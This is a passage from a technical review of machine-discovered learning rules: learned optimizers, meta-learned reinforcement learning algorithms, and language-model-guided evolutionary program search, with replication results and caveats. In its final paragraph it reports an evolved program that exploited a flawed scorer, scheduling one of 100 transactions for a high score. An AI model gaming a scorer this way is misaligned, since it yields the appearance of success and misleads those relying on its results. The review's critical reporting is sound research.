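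VeLO's outer loop had trained it to lower the training loss, but the untuned Adam did this clearly faster. VeLO did better on validation data, which matter more to most users. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this is partly because VeLO reduced the training loss less, which can help on workloads that overfit, as several of these did. VeLO also takes longer per step, so it stops after fewer steps when time is limited.

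The test also showed that VeLO's results can depend on a setting, the planned number of training steps, which the user has to enter. When Rezk and colleagues entered the number of steps that would fit in the allowed time, VeLO reached the training target on OGBG but not on Criteo, and when they entered 75% of that number, the results were reversed. This is a fair objection to the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but it is not a disadvantage compared with Adam, whose learning-rate schedule in the same test also required a planned number of steps. The researchers had set that number at 75% of the benchmark's suggestion.

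Four workloads are too few to settle how good VeLO is in general, and the test did not repeat the 83 original tasks. But the results undermine the economic argument for VeLO. Training it took 4,000 TPU-months, which is worthwhile only if it saves a lot of time on new problems, and in this test it was often slower than a freely available optimizer.

### Less training and a better design

*Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) trained a learned optimizer in 24 GPU-hours and reported that it beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on tasks unlike its training tasks.

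Task augmentation adds variety to a small set of training tasks. It divides a model's initial parameters by a random factor τ and multiplies them by τ whenever the model uses them. The model computes the same outputs but responds differently to training. If τ is 100, a change of 0.001 in a stored parameter has the effect of a change of 0.1. An optimizer that works only at one scale will fail on many of these versions, so the outer loop favours rules that work across scales.

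Moudgil and colleagues also split training into two stages. They first trained the small network that computes the update for each parameter, then froze it and trained an LSTM that outputs a single overall step size. When they trained both at once, the optimizer meta-overfitted.

Celo still did not carry over to very large models, and the step size turned out to be the weak point. Celo2, from February 2026, no longer learns it. The user chooses a learning rate and a schedule, as with AdamW, and the network learns only the rest of the rule. For each weight matrix, a Celo2 step goes as follows:

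1. Update several running averages of the gradient and its square.
2. Feed these, the gradient and the current value of each parameter into a small network with two hidden layers of eight units, which outputs one number per parameter.
3. Apply Muon's operation to the resulting matrix, which makes its singular values roughly equal.
4. Divide the matrix by its root mean square, so that a typical entry has size 1.
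5. Multiply by the learning rate, subtract the result from the weights, and apply weight decay.

The fourth step prevents the network from making updates far too large or too small on a model unlike those it trained on. If the network's outputs for two parameters are 3 and 4, their root mean square is 3.54, and dividing by it gives normalized outputs of 0.85 and 1.13. Outputs of 300 and 400 would give the same result, so the network only has to get the proportions of the updates right.

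Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 on the four tiny image tasks described in the first section. They used persistent evolution strategies, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps split into pieces of 50 steps. The training took 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO's training took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours.

On the language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Celo2 nevertheless remained stable and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. The comparison with AdamW seems fair, because AdamW's settings came from earlier work with a larger tuning budget and the researchers tuned them further. On a 50,000-step image task, 25 times as long as any run used to train Celo2, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

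Moudgil and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing one at a time and training a language model with 30 million parameters. They used a basic version of the design that leaves out Muon's operation.

| Version | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 3.812 |
| 32 units per layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |
| Extra output for the size of each parameter's change | 3.900 |
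| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| 4 units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Making the network larger, adding an output, and removing the normalization each gave it more freedom and made it worse. These variants could express some rules that the basic version could not, but the rules that the search found in the basic version's smaller space worked better on a new task. Task augmentation, which changes the training problems but not the space of rules, had the largest effect.

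Celo2's 4.5-hour search had a much smaller problem to solve than VeLO's four-week search, so it doesn't show that a short search can find what the longer one did not. VeLO had to learn how large its steps should be on any model at any point in training. Celo2 leaves that to the user, who has to try several learning rates. It also takes the scale of its updates and the treatment of matrices from human designs, and uses AdamW for biases and similar parameters.

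Moudgil and colleagues isolated the learned network's contribution by comparing Muon with a modified Celo2 on a language model with 124 million parameters. This version differs from Muon only in applying the matrix operation to the learned network's output instead of a running average of the gradient. The final losses were 3.35588 for the modified Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon, a gap too small to mean much, and the standard Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.368. So on this task the network had learned a substitute for momentum that worked about as well. That is notable for a rule trained only on tiny images, but Celo2 takes more memory because it stores four averages per parameter, while Muon stores one.

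### Training for long runs

Celo2 learned from runs of at most 2,000 steps, whereas language models train for tens or hundreds of thousands. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that the usual training method wastes computation because every run starts from a new random model. The optimizer soon learns to handle the first few hundred steps, but training keeps repeating them and spends little time on the later steps, where the optimizer is more likely to fail.

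The ELO method saves the model at the point in each run where the loss was lowest, just before it levelled off or started to rise. The next run has an 80% chance of continuing from the saved model and otherwise starts afresh. This way, a series of short runs can add up to a very long one. When the chance of continuing was 90%, the longest chain reached step 91,221.

This made the training unstable at first, because an untrained optimizer soon ruins a model that is already well advanced. Huang and colleagues therefore added an expert, an existing optimizer that computes its own update at every step. The model moves to a weighted average of the two results,

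new w = (1 − α) × expert's result + α × learned optimizer's result

where α rises from 0 to 1 during training. The score changes in the same proportion. Early on, it measures how closely the learned optimizer imitates the expert, with more weight on the direction of the update than on its size. By the end, it measures only the loss, so the learned optimizer can go beyond what the expert does. The best expert for Celo2 was Muon.

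The training took less than seven hours on one GPU. With ELO, Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. It also beat AdamW on two image networks, by 0.3 and 2.4 percentage points on ImageNet, when each optimizer used the data augmentation strength that suited it best. But at 1.3 billion parameters, Muon reached the lowest loss, although ELO still improved on plain Celo2.

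Huang and colleagues, who include VeLO co-author James Harrison, acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest training on more than four tiny tasks, which they lacked the resources to try on a large scale, and combining ELO with the approach of µLO, a learned optimizer from 2024. µLO uses human-derived formulas to adjust a network's initial weights and step sizes to its width, so that a rule tuned on narrow networks also suits wide ones.

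## Can machines discover better rules for reinforcement learning?

An optimizer starts from the gradient of a loss that people have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the loss is a large part of the algorithm, so a search can change much more than the size and direction of each step.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the picture on a game screen, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state.

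Suppose an agent estimates that moving right is worth 2. It moves right, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a position where it estimates the best action to be worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference method computes the target

1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

The old estimate was 3.5 below the target, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the agent raises it to 2.35. The 5 in the target is also an estimate, so the agent learns partly from its own predictions. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn after every step instead of only at the end of a game. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 for Atari video games, trains a neural network with this update.

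The data in the earlier sections' supervised tasks contained the right answers, but a reinforcement learning agent isn't told which action was right. Its learning rule must therefore also specify what the agent should predict, where the targets for those predictions come from, and how the predictions should change the policy. The rules in this section cover these choices, and an ordinary optimizer such as Adam then turns the resulting gradient into parameter changes.

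### A rule that found its own value function

Humans invented value functions, and *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a search could find a substitute. With the paper's rule, the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an agent outputs its policy π and, for each state, a vector y of 30 numbers whose meaning the researchers did not specify.

The rule is an LSTM with 256 units. It reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so later events can affect the update for an earlier step. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a flag for the end of the game, the probability of the action taken, and y for the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's parameters move in the direction

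∇ log π(a|s) × π̂ − α ∇KL(y ‖ ŷ)

The first term makes the chosen action a more likely in state s if π̂ is positive and less likely if π̂ is negative. The second term moves y towards its target. KL measures how different two probability distributions are, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The predictions have no effect on the agent's behaviour until the LSTM learns to base π̂ on them, which makes the search difficult. Training became very unstable without several stabilizing terms. But the rule never receives the observation itself or which action was taken, so it can train agents on games with entirely different screens and controls.

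The outer loop used the meta-gradients described in the previous section, backpropagating through five agent updates at a time. It ran 960 agents in parallel across 15 toy environments. Some environments were grids with objects to collect or avoid, and others were chains of states where the first action decides a reward that arrives only at the end. The search took about 10 billion steps and 24 hours on 16 TPU cores.

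To see what the rule had learned, Oh and colleagues fixed an agent's policy and let the rule update only the predictions. Some of the 30 numbers in y became large at rewarding positions in the grid, and the high numbers then spread to neighbouring positions, much as bootstrapped values do. A small network could recover the true values from y almost as well as from ordinary temporal-difference estimates. It could also recover the values for lower discount factors, which a single estimate per state doesn't contain. A version of the rule that was given a standard value function, instead of finding its own, did much worse on the toy tasks.

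Agents trained with LPG scored above human level in 14 of 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in the search. The rule did worse overall than A2C, a standard human-designed method, but beat it in a few games. Oh and colleagues used two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, to choose the best rule and its settings, so the transfer had some help.

The number of games played above human level rose as more toy environments were added to the search, and the chains with delayed rewards made a particularly large difference. A follow-up, *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), kept the same form of update but selected grid worlds automatically, based on how far the learned rule fell short of a reference algorithm.

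### Evolving the loss function

LPG is a set of network weights, but *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* searched for a formula, using AutoML-Zero's regularized evolution. Each candidate is a program of up to 20 operations that computes a loss from one step of experience. The available operations include ready-made neural networks.

The search evaluated about 20,000 programs in 72 hours on 300 CPUs, or roughly one per CPU-hour. Like AutoML-Zero, it used a hurdle, in this case balancing a pole on a cart. By the end, about 70% of the proposed programs duplicated earlier ones, and the hurdle removed about 40% of the rest.

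With two training tasks, balancing the pole and landing a spacecraft, a search from random programs rediscovered the temporal-difference loss

(Q − Y)²

where Q is the current estimate and Y the target, 2 and 5.5 in the example above. With only the pole, it found the same loss without the discount factor. The choice of tasks decided which algorithm came out, as it had in AutoML-Zero.

Starting from DQN's loss raised the performance at the end of the search by 40% and led to a new rule, DQNReg:

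(Q − Y)² + 0.1Q

The new term slightly penalizes high estimates. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives Q = Y − 0.05, so the estimate in the example would settle at 5.45 instead of 5.5. Bootstrapping repeats the reduction at every step. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, this has the same effect as subtracting 0.05 from its reward at every step.

DQN tends to overestimate values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. DQNReg overcorrects, with estimates well below the true values, but it matched or beat DQN on nearly all the small test tasks. It also solved a few tasks on which the other methods never earned a reward. The penalty at each step may help there, because it lowers the estimated values of actions the agent has tried without success below those of actions it hasn't tried.

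DQNReg did well on Atari, although the search had trained it only on three small grid worlds. It scored 65,516 on Road Runner, compared with DQN's 39,544, and 2,390 on Asteroids, compared with DQN's 1,365. The paper reports results for only four Atari games and takes the competitors' scores from earlier publications, so this is weak evidence of a general advantage. The factor of 0.1 is also partly due to the search language, which offered very few constants. More recent systems such as *RLDISCOVER* (2026) use language models to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms.

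### A formula read off a neural network

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* by training a network, then having people write a formula for what it had learned. They started from PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

PPO collects experience with the current policy and then uses that experience for several updates. For each action, it uses the advantage A, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and the ratio r, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Raising r for good actions and lowering it for bad ones improves the policy, but the experience is unreliable for evaluating policies that are very different from the one that collected it. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move r further once it has passed a limit, typically 1.2 for good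 actions and 0.8 for bad ones.

Lu and colleagues replaced this limit with a small neural network that computes a penalty from r and A. They designed the network to express only penalties that meet the conditions of Mirror Learning, a theory that guarantees every such algorithm improves the policy, at least in an idealized setting. They trained the network with evolution strategies on a single task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The learned rule beat PPO on other simulated robots.

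The starting point mattered more than the amount of hardware. The successful network began close to PPO's penalty and trained for two days on four GPUs. A network that began from random weights did much worse after two days of training on several tasks with 350 TPUs, although it was still improving when training stopped.

After plotting the learned penalty, Lu and colleagues picked out two features and wrote a formula that reproduces them, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). An agent using it maximizes rA minus

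max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)) with x = (r − 1)A, if A ≥ 0

max(0, x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)) with x = A log r, if A < 0

For a good action with A = 1, the incentive to raise r further is at 94% of its full strength when r is 1.5, 79% when r is 2 and 42% when r is 3, whereas PPO's drops straight to zero at 1.2. The incentive fades sooner when A is very large, and a very large A may result from an error in the value estimates.

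For a bad action with A = −1, DPO lowers the action's probability to about 56% of its old value. If the probability falls further, DPO pushes it back up. PPO stops lowering the probability at 80% but doesn't raise it if it falls further. Agents trained with DPO therefore keep trying actions that currently look bad. DPO produces this effect through the shape of its penalty alone, whereas people usually add a separate reward for randomness.

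DPO performed as well as the network it imitates and beat PPO on most of the robot tasks, using settings chosen for PPO. The network's penalty had sharp spikes near r = 1, but the researchers left them out of the formula because including them didn't help. They warn that the rule may have adapted to details of the PPO code they used, which favours speed over learning from little experience.

### DiscoRL

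In 2025, Google DeepMind returned to LPG's more ambitious aim with far more computing power. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting rule, DiscoRL, in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. As with LPG, the search decides what agents should predict.

A DiscoRL agent outputs its policy, a conventional value function, and predictions with no preset meaning. A neural network called the meta-network takes as input a stretch of the agent's experience, including the agent's earlier outputs, and produces targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring both closer to their targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the targets are useless at first.

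According to Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, the free predictions in the released version form a vector of 600 numbers, 20 times as many as in LPG. The meta-network has two recurrent parts. One, with 256 units, processes the stretch of experience. The other, with 128 units, carries information from each update to the next for as long as the agent trains, so the rule can treat an experienced agent differently from a new one.

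The outer loop works as follows:

1. Hundreds of agents train in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network.
2. Over 20 updates, each agent collects experience and moves its outputs towards the meta-network's targets.
3. The system estimates how well the updated agent performs and differentiates this result back through the 20 updates to get a meta-gradient.
4. The meta-network changes according to the meta-gradients from all the agents.
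5. When an agent reaches the end of its lifetime, between 20 and 200 million steps, a new one takes its place.

Twenty updates are a very small part of such a lifetime, so this method has the bias described in the previous section towards changes that help soon. Having agents of different ages in the population at least exposes the meta-network to every stage of training.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that new agents trained with it on these games reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than with any earlier rule. This measure drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

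Since the search had used the same 57 games, that result is weak evidence of meta-generalization. Results from environments that the search did not use are better evidence. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the *Nature* paper reports the best published result. On NetHack, a dungeon game with very many possible situations, DiscoRL reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition.

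### What the search cost

The best Disco57 rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three of the longest agent lifetimes. A researcher would use as much experience testing three versions of an algorithm on every game. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) puts the total for all 57 games at about 34 billion steps, only 3.4 times as many as LPG needed in its toy worlds.

The computation required grew much more, because Atari agents process images with large networks and the outer loop has to differentiate through their updates. The second version, Disco103, took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, 320 times as many core-hours as LPG. With two cores per chip, this is about 2,600 chip-days, close to the Lion project's 3,000 and about a fiftieth of what VeLO used. The projects used different generations of chips, and the figure for Disco103 covers only the run that produced it.

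DiscoRL needed relatively few training runs because each run provided a direction for improving the rule, whereas a run in an evolutionary search provides only a score. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had to evaluate thousands of programs to add one term to a known loss, although its result, unlike DiscoRL's, can be written on one line.

### What the rule depends on

The DeepMind researchers also changed parts of the search to see which ones mattered. When they ran it on simple grid worlds instead of Atari games, the resulting rule was much worse. When they added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, to the Atari games, for a total of 103 environments, the resulting rule, Disco103, was stronger than Disco57.

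LPG had shown the same pattern on a smaller scale. A learning rule can be selected only for abilities that its training environments require, and a small grid world requires few. So far, nearly all of the suitable environments have been games that people designed for other people to play.

Removing the conventional value function also made DiscoRL worse. In the LPG experiment, by contrast, the rule that found its own predictions beat the one that received a value function. These results are compatible because the LPG comparison removed the free predictions, while the DiscoRL comparison kept them and removed the value function. Free predictions can therefore be very useful without making the value function unnecessary. In DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues found that they carry information about the near future, such as upcoming large rewards and how random the policy is about to become.

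### Independent tests

Goldie and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that researchers had done very little to compare different ways of meta-learning reinforcement learning algorithms. DeepMind's release of Disco103 allowed others to test at least one of the results.

Gaspard compared it with DQN on six tasks and also ran a small version of the DiscoRL search. This search used 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks, instead of games designed by humans. The search took 225 million agent steps and about 616 GPU-hours. The table shows scores averaged over five agents, and higher is better on every task.

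| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, an algorithm from 2013, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. But the conditions were very different from those of the *Nature* paper. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, and they trained for only 4 million decisions. All the learned rules also used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally well. The test shows that Disco103 isn't the best choice for every small problem, but it doesn't contradict the results with large networks and long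 training.

Gaspard's own rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the study, including these six, so training on even random games can improve a rule. On new games from the same generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, but DQN beat it on every human-designed task. Gaspard can't tell whether this was because the random games were too similar or the search was too short. The random games gave rewards at every step and ended after 128 steps, so they included few actions whose rewards came much later.

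Luo tested how well Disco103 adapts to change in Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. Halfway through training, Luo reversed the controls. Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN, with a normalized score 0.52 higher.

But DQN learns from a store of past experience, and in this test the store held 100,000 steps, most of them from before the reversal. When Luo reduced the store to the size Disco103 used, DQN beat Disco103 by 0.09, and when Luo emptied it at the reversal, DQN's lead grew to 0.32. Most of the discovered rule's apparent advantage had come from an unsuitable setting for DQN. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons involving many new optimizers.

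In other tests, Disco103 beat DQN in a version of Catch that never restarts but lost to it in a tracking task. In DeepSea, where an agent must make a long sequence of correct moves to reach a reward, Disco103, DQN and A2C all reached the same maximum depth, 12, in most of their runs. The search had therefore not produced a better method of exploration, at least for this kind of problem.

Luo also trained 30 agents on the full Atari game Pong, and none learned to play. After a million steps, the first layer of the network Luo examined no longer responded to any of 18 test images, which suggests a problem with the network or its training settings. These runs therefore aren't a failed replication of the DeepMind result. Neither Luo nor Gaspard repeated the original Atari benchmark, which trains each agent for 200 million steps.

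It is also unclear how Disco103 behaves outside the single-agent games it came from. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with other methods in teams whose members all learn at the same time. The paper warns that an agent that learns alongside copies of itself can seem to improve quickly while picking up habits that fail with unfamiliar partners.

Luo's most informative experiments concern the part of the meta-network that stores information from earlier updates. In Catch, Disco103 learned well whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or a thousand times larger than usual. When Luo reset this memory to zero after every update, the rule still worked with the larger rewards but failed with the smaller ones. The memory seems to help the rule adjust to the scale of the rewards, although resetting it made no such difference in a simplified version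 of Breakout. Researchers can work out how a change in scale affects DPO from its formula, but Luo needed hundreds of training runs to find the effect on Disco103.

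## What changes when a language model writes the candidates?

Disco103 is hard to analyse because it consists of network weights. Programs are easier to read, but the searches described so far changed them at random, and most of the changes were useless. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to decide what to change in the code.

### One round of the loop

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, established the method. AlphaEvolve, which the company introduced in 2025, is the best-known successor. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used it to search for learning algorithms. A round went like this:

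1. Pick a program from the population, favouring those with high scores.
2. Send its code to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a one-sentence request to modify it so that it scores better.
3. Run the new program on a few proxy tasks and score it.
4. If it ran properly, add it to the population and start again.

Search with a language model writing the candidates is still evolutionary search, with a different mutation step. The scorer runs every program, so the model only needs to write a good one occasionally.

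Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) survey the results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. FunSearch is best known for finding a large cap set, a set of grid points with no three on a line, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model for most edits and a stronger one for the difficult ones. It found a scheduling method that Google uses in its data centres, and it made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. Outsiders can't easily repeat these results, because they took a lot of computation on Google's own systems. The faster code only speeds up an existing step in Gemini's training, so it isn't a new learning rule.

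### How the edits differ from random mutations

Random changes to a program often break it. The search that led to Lion made no progress until the researchers filtered out invalid programs. Language models are trained on a great deal of working code, so most of what they write runs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a small model, gpt-5-mini, wrote 8,000 programs from scratch for each of several tasks. One task was to plan how to send data cheaply between cloud providers. Many of the programs for it failed, but 62% ran without an error.

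A language model can also make much larger edits, which would almost never work if made at random. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), the model rewrote one whole component with each edit, such as the way a rule computes its training target, because early candidates had structural faults that small edits could not repair.

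However, each edit takes far more computation. AutoML-Zero searched thousands of programs per second on one processor core, while Oved and colleagues measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per evolved program. The difference matters less for learning rules than for most other programs, because training a model with each candidate already takes a lot of computation. In *CliffSearch*, Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) searched for optimizers by training small language models, with a population of eight and three generations. The calls to Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than about $10 per run, and training took most of the running time.

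The largest difference is that a language model has been trained on the published literature. In the terms of Levin search, it supplies a probability distribution in which familiar ideas have short descriptions, so a rule that would take a hundred bits to specify in a blind search may take only a few. How well a model uses this knowledge during a search is a separate matter. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning routes and packing boxes, and analysed 72,000 candidates. Some models that were equally good at solving the tasks directly got very different results from evolution. The models that did better in evolution made frequent small improvements close to their best solutions so far, and the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its success.

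The finding about small improvements is partly true by definition, since a run that sets more records will usually end with a higher score. The result on novelty is more surprising, because older evolutionary methods often include steps to keep their populations varied.

### A preference loss and a poker algorithm

An early learning rule from this kind of search was DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and others published in 2024. It is a loss for training language models on human choices between pairs of answers. The standard method, direct preference optimization, computes a number x that rises as the model shifts towards the preferred answer, and minimizes log(1 + e^(−x)). GPT-4 proposed alternatives in code, received the scores of models trained with them, and proposed more. DiscoPOP blends the standard loss with an exponential one:

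(1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/0.05))

This loss rises from 0.79 to 0.87 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. Because x starts at 0, training first pushes the model away from the preferred answer, which few people would deliberately design a loss to do.

Li and colleagues worked on games with hidden information, such as poker. They started from a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which repeatedly plays a game against itself. For every decision, CFR adds up the regret of each action, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −2, it will next raise three quarters of the time, call one quarter and never fold. It returns an average of the strategies from all iterations.

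The language model could rewrite the three parts of the code that add up regrets, turn them into a strategy, and combine the strategies into the average. The score was exploitability after 1,000 iterations. Exploitability is how much a player could gain, on average, by switching to the best reply to the others, so lower is better. The search used four small games, and the researchers tested the result on 14 others, including larger versions of those four.

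The best program, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than seven human-designed algorithms on 15 of the 18 games and was among the top three on the rest. Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time. The table gives the results as multiples of the full program's exploitability, converted from logarithmic scores.

| Part removed | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility tracking | 7 times | 1.07 times |
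| Regret boosting | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Prediction | 11 million times | 8 times |
| Asymmetric discounting | 16,000 times | 12 times |
| Warm start | 180,000 times | 100 times |
| All but the last three parts (WOP-CFR) | 6 times | 0.76 times |

The warm start leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average so that poor early strategies don't affect it. Asymmetric discounting shrinks negative regrets quickly. With the evolved exponent of −0.1, the usual discount formula keeps at most half of a negative regret at each iteration, so less than a thousandth is left after ten iterations. Prediction bases the next strategy on an estimate of future regrets.

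The other two parts are a clear case of meta-overfitting, since they greatly improved results on the games used in the search but made little difference elsewhere. WOP-CFR, a simpler version in which the researchers kept only the three important parts, was worse on the training games but about a quarter less exploitable on the test games. Results on the test games had already helped identify the important parts, so this gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The warm start may also need adjusting for other uses, since its 500 iterations are exactly half the number used in the tests. The same team evolved and then simplified a second kind of game-playing algorithm, PSRO, which trains a growing collection of strategies against each other.

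### Reinforcement learning without the usual parts

Sygkounas and colleagues tried to stop their language models from writing down a known algorithm. They banned temporal-difference errors, bootstrapped values and actor-critic designs, in which a policy and a value function learn together. They tested each candidate in 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a ten-generation search used around 1,200 GPU-hours.

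The choice of language model made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from two runs with GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 and 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.47 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers continued with the two GPT-5.2 rules, which both learn to predict what the environment will do. CG-FPD uses these predictions to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans, while DF-CWP-CP improves the policy by backpropagating through the predicted steps.

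The table compares them with the best of four standard algorithms, PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC, on six of the ten test tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | In the search? | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| Lunar Lander | Yes | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
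| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

On two of the remaining four tasks, every algorithm that ran reached the maximum score, and on the other two a standard algorithm was ahead. The result on Swimmer is impressive for a task the search had not used. But on the two hardest walking and running tasks, the evolved rules scored about half as much as SAC or less. The scores are also the best from each training run, and the evolved rules often got worse afterwards. A language model had also suggested ranges for the evolved rules' constants, and a separate tuning stage had picked the best values. The tests of Disco103 against DQN showed how much one unsuitable setting can distort such a comparison.

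Banning value functions may have hurt performance less than expected. When the researchers added one to CG-FPD, its best score on Lunar Lander fell from 241 to 195, although results varied less between runs. DiscoRL, by contrast, got worse without its value function. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their algorithms as new combinations of existing mechanisms and don't claim a fundamentally new form of update. The ban ruled out the most familiar designs but still allowed other established ideas, such as learning from a predictive model of the environment.

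### An optimizer built on Muon

In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (July 2026) used language-model agents to find RS-MR, an optimizer for weight matrices. The agents have four roles: suggesting hypotheses, turning them into candidate optimizers, compiling and testing the candidates, and reviewing the results. The candidates are programs in a small language whose building blocks include momentum, signs, row normalization and Muon's matrix operation. Before any training, a compiler rejects programs whose parts don't fit together. If the search stalls because the language is too limited, the system can add simple combinations of existing blocks.

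One step of RS-MR works as follows:

1. Update a running average of the gradient.
2. Scale every row of this average to the same length, then apply Muon's operation, which evens out the singular values.
3. Divide the result by a damping factor.
4. Split the matrix into blocks and shrink each block according to how well it agrees with the gradient, both now and over roughly the last ten steps.

In the last step, agreement is a number c between −1 and 1, and the part that depends on the current gradient multiplies the block by

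1 / (1 + e^(−c/0.15))

With c = 0.3, the block keeps 88% of its update, and with c = −0.3 it keeps only 12%. The second factor then shrinks the update further. The damping in step 3 probably contributes little, because its formula always gives a value between 1.15 and 1.3 before a final limit, so it does little more than slightly lowering the learning rate would.

In its own test, the team trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 steps with each optimizer. RS-MR reached 0.798 bits per byte, compared with 0.803 for Muon, 0.898 for AdamW and 0.920 for Lion. Lower is better, because bits per byte measures how many bits the model uses to encode each byte of new text. RS-MR was ahead of Muon at every checkpoint and used only 0.4% more optimizer memory.

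AdamW's result casts some doubt on the comparison. In the careful benchmark by Wen and colleagues, AdamW needed only about 10% more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss at a similar size. Here it finished with a loss 12% higher. The run was short for such a large model, about three tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the gap, but AdamW's settings were probably also poor. RS-MR's lead over Muon is only 0.6%, and better settings for Muon could remove it. Li, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why RS-MR beats Muon and that it needs tests on larger models and longer runs.

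All the scores given here for VAD-CFR, the evolved reinforcement learning rules and RS-MR come from the groups that found them. Lion, VeLO and Disco103 looked less impressive in some later tests by other researchers, so the scores above need independent testing too.

### How much does the evolution contribute?

A language model can also find programs without evolution. It can write many independent solutions from the task description alone, and the researchers keep the best. This is random search, but the candidates are much better than random instructions. If it works as well as evolution, the population and the selection of parents are unnecessary.

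Two papers from the same group at IBM, from September and October 2026, tested how well the evolutionary part works. The first, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), ran three evolutionary systems on three computer-systems tasks and two geometry problems, with 40 runs of 200 iterations per system on each task. Papers in this field often report only one to three runs, which is unreliable. For example, on the task of sending data between clouds, EvoX came last on average in single runs but first when each system kept the best of its 40. The best number of iterations also varied. On one task, one system gained nothing after 40 iterations, so the rest of its budget would have been better used on more runs.

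Running more searches also exposed a flaw in a scorer. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one program scored about four times as high as any earlier result. It had scheduled only one of the 100 transactions, and the scorer did not check for missing ones.

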